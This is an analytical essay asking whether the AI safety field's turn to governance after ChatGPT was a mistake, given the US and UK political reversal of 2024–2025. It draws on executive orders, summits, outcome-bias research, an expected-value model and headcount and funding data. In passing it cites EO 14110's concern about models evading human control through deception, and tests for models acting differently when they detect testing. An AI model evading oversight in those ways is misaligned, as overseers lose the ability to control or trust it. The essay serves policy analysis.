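# Did the political reversal of 2024–2025 show that AI safety's turn to governance was a mistake?

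## The shift toward governance and the reversal of 2024–2025

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The researchers, advocates and funders engaged in it, together with the organisations they run or pay for, are usually called the AI safety field. The subject had little place in national politics before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Governments then took an interest, and the field put a large share of its money, people and attention into laws, government institutions and international agreements, a decision referred to here as the governance bet. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, governments turned away from AI safety, the US federal government most sharply. This political reversal undid part of what the field had worked for and raised the question of whether the bet had been a mistake.

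### Technical research, governance work and timelines

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to measure and understand how those systems behave. They might test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, or look for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test. People in governance work on the rules and institutions around AI systems. They research policy, advocate for bills, work in government, or negotiate company commitments and treaties.

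The best-known document of the period, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), made both technical and governance demands. It asked developers to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, and it called for new regulators, official tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing system and legal liability for harm caused by AI. It also called for public funding of technical safety research, which is a governance demand with a technical purpose. The government testing institutes founded later that year similarly combine the two, since much of their work is the measurement of models by government researchers.

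Much of the field's planning depends on guesses about when AI will be able to transform or endanger the world. Short timelines are the belief that this is likely within a few years. This belief is separate from views about how large the danger is, so someone who expects such systems by 2030 may still think the risk is modest. Timelines affect planning because research programmes and laws are slow. Someone who thinks the world has five years will see little use in a line of theory that needs fifteen, or in a regulator that needs ten to become effective. But people could want governments to act quickly without believing in short timelines. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that promoted the pause letter, conceded that nobody could know with certainty how close human-level general AI was, and argued that societies needed time to adapt in any case.

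### From ChatGPT to the first institutes

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and within four months 58 percent of US adults had heard of it (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Organisations working on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, believed a policy window (a limited period in which officials are unusually ready to act on an issue) was opening. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes them as working hard to use that window.

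The first big public event was the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published on 22 March 2023. It collected more than 31,000 signatures. Early signatories included Elon Musk and two of the most prominent scientists in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No major developer stopped. Kraus describes an industry speeding up in the months after ChatGPT's release, when managers at Google declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Musk began planning his own AI company.

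Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released a much shorter text, a single sentence with a more surprising list of signatories. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they held that the world should make it "a global priority" to lower the chance of AI wiping out humanity, as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the systems in question. Meta's leaders did not. The sentence contained no policy, so people who disagreed about every remedy could still sign it.

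The US government began with voluntary commitments, which the leading developers made to the White House in 2023. Kraus notes that these became the basis of a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued later that year. President Joe Biden went further on 30 October 2023 and signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The order's guiding principles cover workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy as well as safety.

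What mattered most to the AI safety field was a few pages in section 4. They concern the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Biden's drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
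- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model with the dangerous ability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from accessing that ability.

Companies building such models, or intending to, had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to report whatever tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. Because nobody could say in advance which models would be dangerous, the order used computing power as a proxy for danger. Until the Commerce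 Department wrote a better rule, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

The reporting section created a duty to inform, but it gave no official the power to hold back a model. The duty's legal basis was also weak. Biden rested it on the Defense Production Act, an older statute about industry and national defence. Both chambers of Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024 but passed no law that would have kept the duty in place, so a later president could cancel it without Congress.

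Two days after Biden signed, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and failures of control as particular concerns. The signatories' only specific commitments were to cooperate further and hold more summits.

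The summit's more lasting result was a new kind of public body. Earlier in 2023, Britain had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which a minister described to Parliament as the world's first, and its job was to test models and do research inside government. The United States launched its own institute in the month of the summit, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for others, and in November 2024 an international network of institutes met in San Francisco.

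The European Union chose binding law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, as safety advocates had pushed for it to do. The rules for these models stayed in the Act despite opposition in late 2023 from France, Germany and Italy, which argued for voluntary self-regulation instead. France had proposed covering such models in 2022, and Kraus attributes its change of position partly to concern for the French start-up Mistral.

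### The reversal

France's change of mind shows that some governments had become less supportive of AI regulation well before American politics turned against it. The first large defeat in the United States came on 29 September 2024, when California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill, which the state legislature had passed in August, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

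In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's approach but agreed with its author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He noted that the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed a little over eight months later, was already developing evidence-based guidance.

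Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024. A month later, Leicht judged that Biden's order was at risk, and with it the institute's power and reach.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the afternoon of his inauguration, 20 January 2025, when he signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a list of Biden-era measures to cancel. The list has 78 entries, according to the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg), between an order on workplace vaccination rules and one imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening paragraph, which gives the grounds for all the rescissions, Trump objects to diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

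Three days later, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in a separate order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The first order had cancelled Biden's Order 14110, but that did not by itself undo what agencies had done in fifteen months of carrying it out. Trump therefore told senior advisers to review everything done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The same advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan. Neither January order mentions the AI Safety Institute, which kept its name until June.

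Vice President JD Vance presented the new administration's position on AI to the rest of the world at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in a series that began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul. Its French hosts had started planning it as an "AI Action Summit", with a heavier emphasis on investment, before Trump's election. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance opened by saying that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His four points were that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the technology would serve American workers. The line people remembered, as printed in The Spectator's *JD Vance's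 full speech on AI and the EU*, was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

Much of the speech was about Europe. Vance attacked EU rules on online content and data protection by name and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Los Angeles Times, in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), reported the speech as a sign of a widening rift over the future of AI. Near the end, Vance said none of this meant "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", a qualification that later accounts often leave out. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

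Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Under the government's plan in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team. It also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its concerns. How much of this was relabelling is debatable, and Kraus allows that one could see it as largely a rebranding.

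On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

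The duties listed below that quotation are less dramatic. CAISI would stay inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These risks match the first two dangers in Biden's definition fairly closely. The third, a model that evades human control, is missing, although the list covers hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. CAISI would also have two new duties, to assess the state of international AI competition and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

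Later that month, the G7 leaders met in Canada and issued a statement on AI and prosperity. The G7's 2023 code of conduct had recommended testing whether models could replicate themselves, but Kraus points out that the new statement does not contain the word "safety".

US politics shifted again in 2026. Platformer reported in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials and that the administration had begun discussing government review of new models before release. It also reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had said they would give CAISI early access to their models. Any judgment made in early 2025 about the turn to governance therefore has to be re-examined.

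## What it would mean for the bet to have been a mistake

The governance bet looked like a failure in the summer of 2025 but rather better by November 2026. The Trump administration had become more open to testing new models, and *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described the midterm elections as a success for advocates of AI regulation, though it called the issue's effect on congressional races unclear. A verdict based on results therefore depends on when it is made, even though the decisions of 2023 stayed the same, and this one could change again.

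The governance bet could be a mistake in two senses. It was a mistake ex post if something else would have gone better. It was a mistake ex ante only if the people who made it should have chosen differently on the evidence they had at the time. Either could be true without the other.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

People tend to infer that a decision was bad because it turned out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and a bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85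 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died. The physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. When the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, showing each only one ending. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

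Hindsight bias is a separate error in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey kept it out of their experiments by telling participants the odds. There were no agreed odds for the governance bet, so a critic in 2025 could easily make both errors, remembering the reversal as obvious and then judging the decision more harshly because the reversal happened.

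People also judge a decision by how the rejected option turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a guaranteed $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Similarly, the governance bet could look wiser if technical research disappoints than if it succeeds, regardless of what anyone could have known in 2023.

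Baron and Hershey allow two uses of outcomes as evidence. If we don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result suggests that the odds were poor. Results also help with the next decision of the same kind, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps you learn what is in it. Both uses apply here, but only weakly, because the reversal is a single outcome. Outsiders can't see everything that funders and advocates knew, and the field will face other policy windows, so the reversal is some evidence of how fragile policy gains are.

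Baron and Hershey advise analysing a decision from the position of the person who made it. For the governance bet, that means reading what people wrote before the reversal, and some of them were wary. In late 2020, Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* set out the thinking of Open Philanthropy, which has funded AI safety work since 2015 and is now called Coefficient Giving. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published *How major governments can help with the most important century* a month before the pause letter. He was "honestly nervous" about most ways governments might get involved. He thought governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and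 he wanted governments to build expertise and keep their options open.

However, these warnings were not predictions of what happened. Karnofsky worried about rules that nobody could remove, but Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Old warnings are also easy to overrate, because a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments that pointed towards it. Baron and Hershey found some evidence of this in their data.

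### Rules now, a position for later, or delay

Whether the bet failed also depends on what it was for. Leicht said the same in December 2024 about whether safety-focused policy had moved too soon. Some advocates wanted binding rules at once because they thought this was the only chance to get them. On that view they were not too hasty, and if anything they should have pushed harder, since they had won so little binding and lasting law. Others wanted a strong position for the next round of policymaking. For them, Leicht thought the push might have been a mistake, because it antagonised people whose support they would need later. His yardstick was the chance of passing comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028, and he doubted that two years of advocacy had raised it much.

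A third aim is delay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's older research organisations, announced in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, partly to buy researchers more time. The AI Futures Project recommends something similar in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. People with this aim should measure success by how many years they gain.

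Biden's reporting requirement scores very differently on these three measures. It failed almost completely for someone who wanted permanent binding rules, and it gained little or no time. But if carrying out the order left the government with people who know how to test a model, it may have helped someone preparing for the next policy window a good deal.

The sensible aim depends partly on how soon dangerous AI systems will arrive. Someone who expects them within three years has little use for a strong position in 2030. In arguing for patience, Leicht also assumes that AI will become dangerous fairly smoothly, with visible harms along the way that would give advocates a better moment to act. He concedes that some serious scholars reject this assumption, and that his argument is less persuasive if they are right.

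The field never settled on one aim. *Have we already lost* (2026), a retrospective by a participant on the forum LessWrong, describes "the plan" as of mid-2024. The first step was to buy time, mainly through red lines and companies' promises to stop if tests found dangerous abilities. Researchers would then use AI systems that were powerful, but not too powerful, to help with the remaining technical and policy problems. A commenter objected that this was one group's plan, not the whole field's, and that others had been working to ensure different plans were under way too.

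### Whose decision, and which dollar

That objection matters for assigning blame. The governance bet was the combined result of many choices by funders, organisations and individuals, and nobody decided the overall allocation. Each choice could have been sensible and the field could still have misallocated its resources, for instance if several funders each assumed that someone else was paying for research.

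Even a single large funder may not be fully unified. Berger (2025), who runs Open Philanthropy, warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it was increasingly wrong to see the organization as one funder making decisions from the top. About 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024 came from donors other than its main backer, Good Ventures, and those donors had their own causes and limits.

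The field could also have been right to invest heavily in governance and still have gone somewhat too far. Few people would say it should have done no governance work at all, but the last million dollars or the last ten people might have done more good elsewhere, especially since returns usually diminish as more money goes into either kind of work.

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and Berger came to think that it should have expanded this spending sooner. He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff, and disappointment with earlier technical grants, which had kept the organisation from noticing quickly enough that better AI models were making the research more fruitful. He did not say that governance had used up the money, so his regret about research does not imply that the organisation had bet too much on governance.

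More recent figures make a simple trade of technical work for governance look even less likely. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It says its main constraint is staff time. If money was not the scarce resource, the governance bet mainly took people and attention away from technical work. That loss is hard to measure because only people who could have done either kind of work count towards it, and many who are good at drafting bills could not have done machine learning research.

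### The argument in seven premises

The case that the governance bet was a mistake can be broken into seven claims:

1. After 2022 the field put a large share of its resources into governance work.
2. Short timelines drove that choice.
3. The gains rested on a narrow policy window and on a small elite of officials and experts, without broad public support.
4. The political reversal destroyed most of those gains.
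5. The push provoked lasting opposition.
6. Technical research would have reduced risk more.
7. All this was foreseeable.

Few critics need all seven. The table shows what the different charges require.

| Charge | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| The bet turned out worse than research would have | 1 and 6, usually argued from 4 or 5 |
| The bet was a bad decision | 1 and 7: people should have expected research to do more |
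| The push did more harm than good | 5, in a strong form |
| The field chose the wrong governance strategy | 3, 4 or 5, plus a better strategy that was available |
| Short timelines led the field astray | 2, plus whatever one of the charges above needs |

The charge of bad judgement does not depend on the reversal. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still made a bad decision, and a bet on friendly politics could likewise have been reckless even if the politics had stayed friendly. The charge requires evidence, available at the time, that the gains were likely to be lost or that research was the better use of the resources. Berger's testimony counts somewhat against it, since he wrote in March 2025 that he had not predicted how strongly opponents would mobilise, though he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in ways they could have avoided. *Have we already lost* is harsher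 and treats the failure of several governance plans as a sign of personal naivety in 2024, but that judgement was made in 2026 and may reflect hindsight bias.

The charge of harm is unusual because it requires no comparison with technical research. If the push made things worse, not spending the money at all would have been better. A commenter on the forum post *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that the safety movement achieved the exact opposite of its goals by sparking an arms race. The commenter also blames the botched attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, so the complaint covers more than governance work. To blame the governance bet for the damage, a critic would have to show that the advocacy caused the opposition, and that companies with billions of dollars at stake would not have organised anyway.

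Short timelines can be used to argue for or against a turn to governance. *Quick Thoughts on A.I. Governance* explains why one person moved from technical work towards policy. Pessimists complain that there is too little time and that nobody has a way to put alignment researchers' progress into practice, and this person saw both as governance problems. But someone with the same timelines could conclude that laws are too slow to matter. If something other than short timelines motivated the shift, the bet may still have been a mistake, but we would learn little from its failure about whether to plan around short timelines.

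### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. The numbers are invented. Suppose a unit of governance work is worth 1 if politics stays friendly. If politics turns, only the surviving share is left, the fraction of the gains that outlasts the reversal. Call it *s*. With a 50 percent chance of a turn, the expected value of the unit is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *s* = 0.5 + 0.5*s*

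Suppose also that the same resources would be worth 0.6 in technical research, whatever happens in politics. If 30 percent of the gains would survive, governance is worth 0.65 and the bet is right. If only 10 percent would survive, it is worth 0.55 and the bet is wrong. The break-even point is *s* = 0.2.

Now suppose that *s* is 0.3 and politics does turn. Governance has delivered 0.3, half of the 0.6 that research would have delivered. As in the heart-surgery case, the bet was still the right decision on these odds, so the reversal alone can't settle whether it was a mistake. The value of *s* measured in 2026 matters for judging the outcome, but judging the decision requires the value a sensible person would have guessed in 2023.

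The answer also depends heavily on the chance of a political reversal. If that chance is 70 percent, about 43 percent of the gains from governance would have to survive a reversal for governance to match research. If it is 30 percent, governance would do better than research even if none of the gains survived.

Backlash can push *s* below zero. If advocates make enemies who then block measures that would otherwise have passed, a political reversal leaves the field worse off than if it had done nothing. With even odds of a reversal, the expected value of governance falls to 0.25 if *s* is −0.5, less than half that of research, and to zero if *s* is −1.

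Funders knew about this kind of risk before the bet. The Open Philanthropy post from 2020 compares two grants of $1 million. One has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, which cuts its average to 20. Muehlhauser added that he had more often been unsure whether a grant would help or harm in AI governance than in technical alignment research. So funders could foresee in 2020 that *s* might be negative, but not its likely size.

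## How much went to governance, and whether short timelines were the reason

The first two premises are factual claims that the field put a large share of its resources into governance work after 2022 and that it did so because of short timelines. The first is roughly right, although the field never became mostly about governance. The second looks mostly wrong.

### People

In the most detailed headcount, from September 2025, one researcher estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety research and 500 on non-technical work, which is mostly policy research, advocacy and jobs in government. The researcher searched for organisations working on AI safety and estimated the number of people at each after visiting its website. The same researcher's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. At face value, technical research doubled in three years, while governance work grew fivefold,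 from a quarter of the field to nearly half.

This comparison exaggerates the change, because the later count includes organisations that the earlier one missed. If every organisation on the 2025 list had opened at its present size, the field in 2022 would have had about 700 people, with roughly 290 of them, or 42 percent, doing governance work. Governance would have gained only two percentage points since. This estimate probably overcorrects, because it ignores growth inside organisations, and policy groups had more reason than most to grow after ChatGPT. The true governance share in 2022 was probably between 25 and 42 percent.

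The share of people now working on governance depends on how one classifies those whose work serves both governance and technical research. About 100 of the technical staff on the list run evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. They work at the UK's institute and at two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research. Much of the purpose of their work is to tell companies and governments when a limit should apply. Another 100 or so work for training programmes, shared offices and similar bodies that support researchers. On the governance side, 85 people work for the EU's AI Office, the UK institute or CAISI. Governments pay them, so they are more a result of the turn to governance than part of what the field spent on it.

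| Way of counting | Technical | Governance | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 list as it stands | 620 | 489 | 44% |
| Evaluation staff count as governance | 520 | 589 | 53% |
| Training programmes and shared offices left out | 522 | 489 | 48% |
| Staff of the UK institute, CAISI and the EU AI Office left out | 570 | 404 | 41% |
| Large AI companies have three times the technical safety staff listed | 800 | 489 | 38% |

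The last row is only an illustration, but the true figure may well lie in that direction. The list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers objected that the Anthropic and DeepMind numbers were too low, and one put DeepMind's team at more than 40. The list also has 25 governance staff at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the most advanced AI.

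Governance has a majority only if people who test models count as policy staff. By the other counts, its share is between 38 and 48 percent. That is a large share, as premise 1 requires, but "governance-heavy" is the wrong description.

### Money

Governance's share of grants in 2023 was close to its share of people. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, puts governance grants at $18.4 million in 2023, up from $10.3 million the year before, $3.6 million in 2021 and only $0.4 million in 2018. Technical safety still received more in 2023, at $24.6 million, so governance had about 43 percent of the two combined.

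In the dataset, governance funding grew 46-fold in five years, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of 2018 as the starting point. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was already backing governance in 2019, when it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That commitment is three times the dataset's governance total for 2023, and it came more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

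Field-building has received more money than either governance or technical research. Of $764 million in itemised grants and programme budgets, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* assigns $326 million to field-building, meaning the funds, fellowships and other infrastructure that support people in the field. The categories are loose. Field-building includes the money that Britain set aside for its taskforce on advanced models, while the EU AI Office's budget counts as evaluations and the headcount puts that office's staff under governance. Evaluations had no itemised money before 2024 and then received about $97 million, most of it from the Canadian, Australian and European governments. Counting all these sums as governance would make it possible to argue that governance took over the field, but they are largely public money that would not otherwise have gone to technical researchers. Advocates of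 governance work could reasonably count some of that money as one of its achievements.

Open Philanthropy's own grants are better evidence for the critics. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* tallies these grants, sorting them mostly by title. Excluding evaluations, it finds $62 million for technical safety in 2022, $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024, a fall of 83 percent. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68 percent of the technical grants listed for 2024 when the tally was made. Berger gives a higher total for that year, the roughly $50 million mentioned earlier, and says about half went to benchmarks for AI agents. That would leave about $25 million for everything else and make the fall about 60 percent. The two methods don't match exactly, but both show that the field's main funder cut back on non-evaluation research while governance was growing.

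Governance did not necessarily take the money. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, blamed difficulty with hiring, as Berger did. A funder that can't find enough technical grantmakers would have had the same trouble without a governance programme. Favaloro added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent proposals that were ready to fund. Whether research could have absorbed more money is a question for later.

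Technical researchers lost another funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the exchange, had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety that year, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Some of the decline in research money after 2022 therefore resulted from fraud rather than a change of strategy.

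Since then, funding has shifted back towards research. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The grant is the funder's largest for AI safety and almost nine times the dataset's figure for all governance grants in 2023. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, announced more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

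Other donors' giving is growing quickly too. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Longview, which advises philanthropists, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, plans to give $100 million in 2026. These totals do not separate research from governance. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, with very few advisers able to vet the opportunities. If the field ever spent too little on research relative to governance, it did so mainly in 2023 and 2024, and more because it lacked grantmakers than because it lacked money.

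### Motives

Short timelines don't explain the shift to governance well. If they had driven it, the people with the shortest timelines should have moved furthest into governance, and they should have moved when their timelines shortened, but the evidence doesn't support either pattern well.

Some of the largest governance efforts started from much longer timelines. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has about 40 people in the headcount, more than any other policy group outside government. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) traces the organisation's founding ten years earlier to the belief that AI would probably transform the world "in the coming decades". Open Philanthropy's early case for working on AI was similar, and Berger quotes Karnofsky writing in 2016 that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Someone with that view could think transformative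 AI was probably a long way off and still want to spend $55 million on a policy centre, because the case for building institutions that take a decade to mature is stronger when there is more time.

Many people with short timelines, on the other hand, put much of their effort into technical work. The mid-2024 plan described earlier, to buy time and then use AI systems to help solve the remaining problems, assumed that researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment by themselves. According to the participant who set it out in April 2026, the plan led people to do four things:

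- invest heavily in Anthropic, as a place to do technical research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to buy influence;
- steer talent into evaluations, partly to build political will and partly because a company can't promise to stop at a dangerous ability without a test for it;
- develop methods for aligning or controlling the models that already existed;
- scope out research that was not yet feasible, such as reverse-engineering the inner workings of neural networks, so that AI systems could later be put to work on it.

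The governance parts of the plan were red lines and company promises, not lobbying for laws. People pursued them because they thought an immediate halt to AI development was politically impossible. The least effort went to turning AI assistance into solutions, and many people hoped to improvise that step when the time came.

The commenter who said this was one group's plan identified the group as Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. If short timelines naturally pushed people out of research and into policy, it should have happened in places like this influential group, but its members mostly did research.

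MIRI is the best case for premise 2. It began an engineering-heavy programme of alignment research in 2017, and in December 2020 its leadership wrote that the programme had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it turned to policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and greater hope that governments might agree to stop.

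The words "in time" matter because the failure of a three-year research programme would be a poor reason to demote alignment research if dangerous AI were 50 years away. MIRI's pessimism therefore depended on a deadline, but MIRI wrote in its strategy update that it "already had short timelines" before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although those models made some of its staff more pessimistic about how little work remained before someone could build a catastrophic system. The new development was that people were listening. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum later in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, who attended,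 wrote that nobody at MIRI would have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

Even MIRI's timelines were longer than its reputation suggests. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate of the time until human-level general AI was nine years and the mean was 14.6. One person said 52. On those timelines, a law passed in 2025 or 2026 would still be useful, and so would a five-year research project.

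In a footnote to the update, one person at MIRI disagreed with the change, arguing that research was the organisation's greater advantage in the medium to long term, that the policy debate most lacked technical work to support safety standards, and that substantial regulatory success was unlikely in the next one to three years. The dissenter was right about federal regulation in the United States, which makes the footnote one of the better pieces of evidence that people could have foreseen the difficulty. MIRI's change of strategy moved few resources, though. According to the headcount, MIRI had ten technical staff before the change and five people in advocacy after it. In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), said that the organisation still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

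Open Philanthropy's reasons matter more because it had far more money. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) describes a review, begun at the end of 2022, of how to divide funds between global health and catastrophic risks. The review favoured putting more into catastrophic risks, for several reasons that had little to do with when dangerous AI would arrive. One was the collapse of the FTX fund, which Open Philanthropy had expected to give tens of billions of dollars. The collapse more than halved the money that the field could expect. By default, Berger's colleagues assume that the total value of grants in an area grows with the logarithm of the money spent. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to 1/*M*, where *M* is total spending, so halving *M* doubles that value. This argument applies equally whether dangerous AI is five or fifty years off, and to research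 as well as governance.

Another reason was tractability. Berger pointed to new legislation, high-level international meetings, the AI safety institutes, and a much wider range of ideas that people now considered possible. This is the only reason in the review that favours governance in particular, and it amounts to demand from officials. Berger also cited rapid progress in AI, which had led him to expect AI to transform the world more than he had thought. In his view, that made avoiding a bad outcome more important, though some of his colleagues had already assumed breakthroughs of this kind. This is close to a belief in short timelines, but it concerns the size of AI's effects as much as their date. Berger wrote that grants for catastrophic risks hadn't increased much by the end of 2023, though staff had grown that year and made up most of the expansion.

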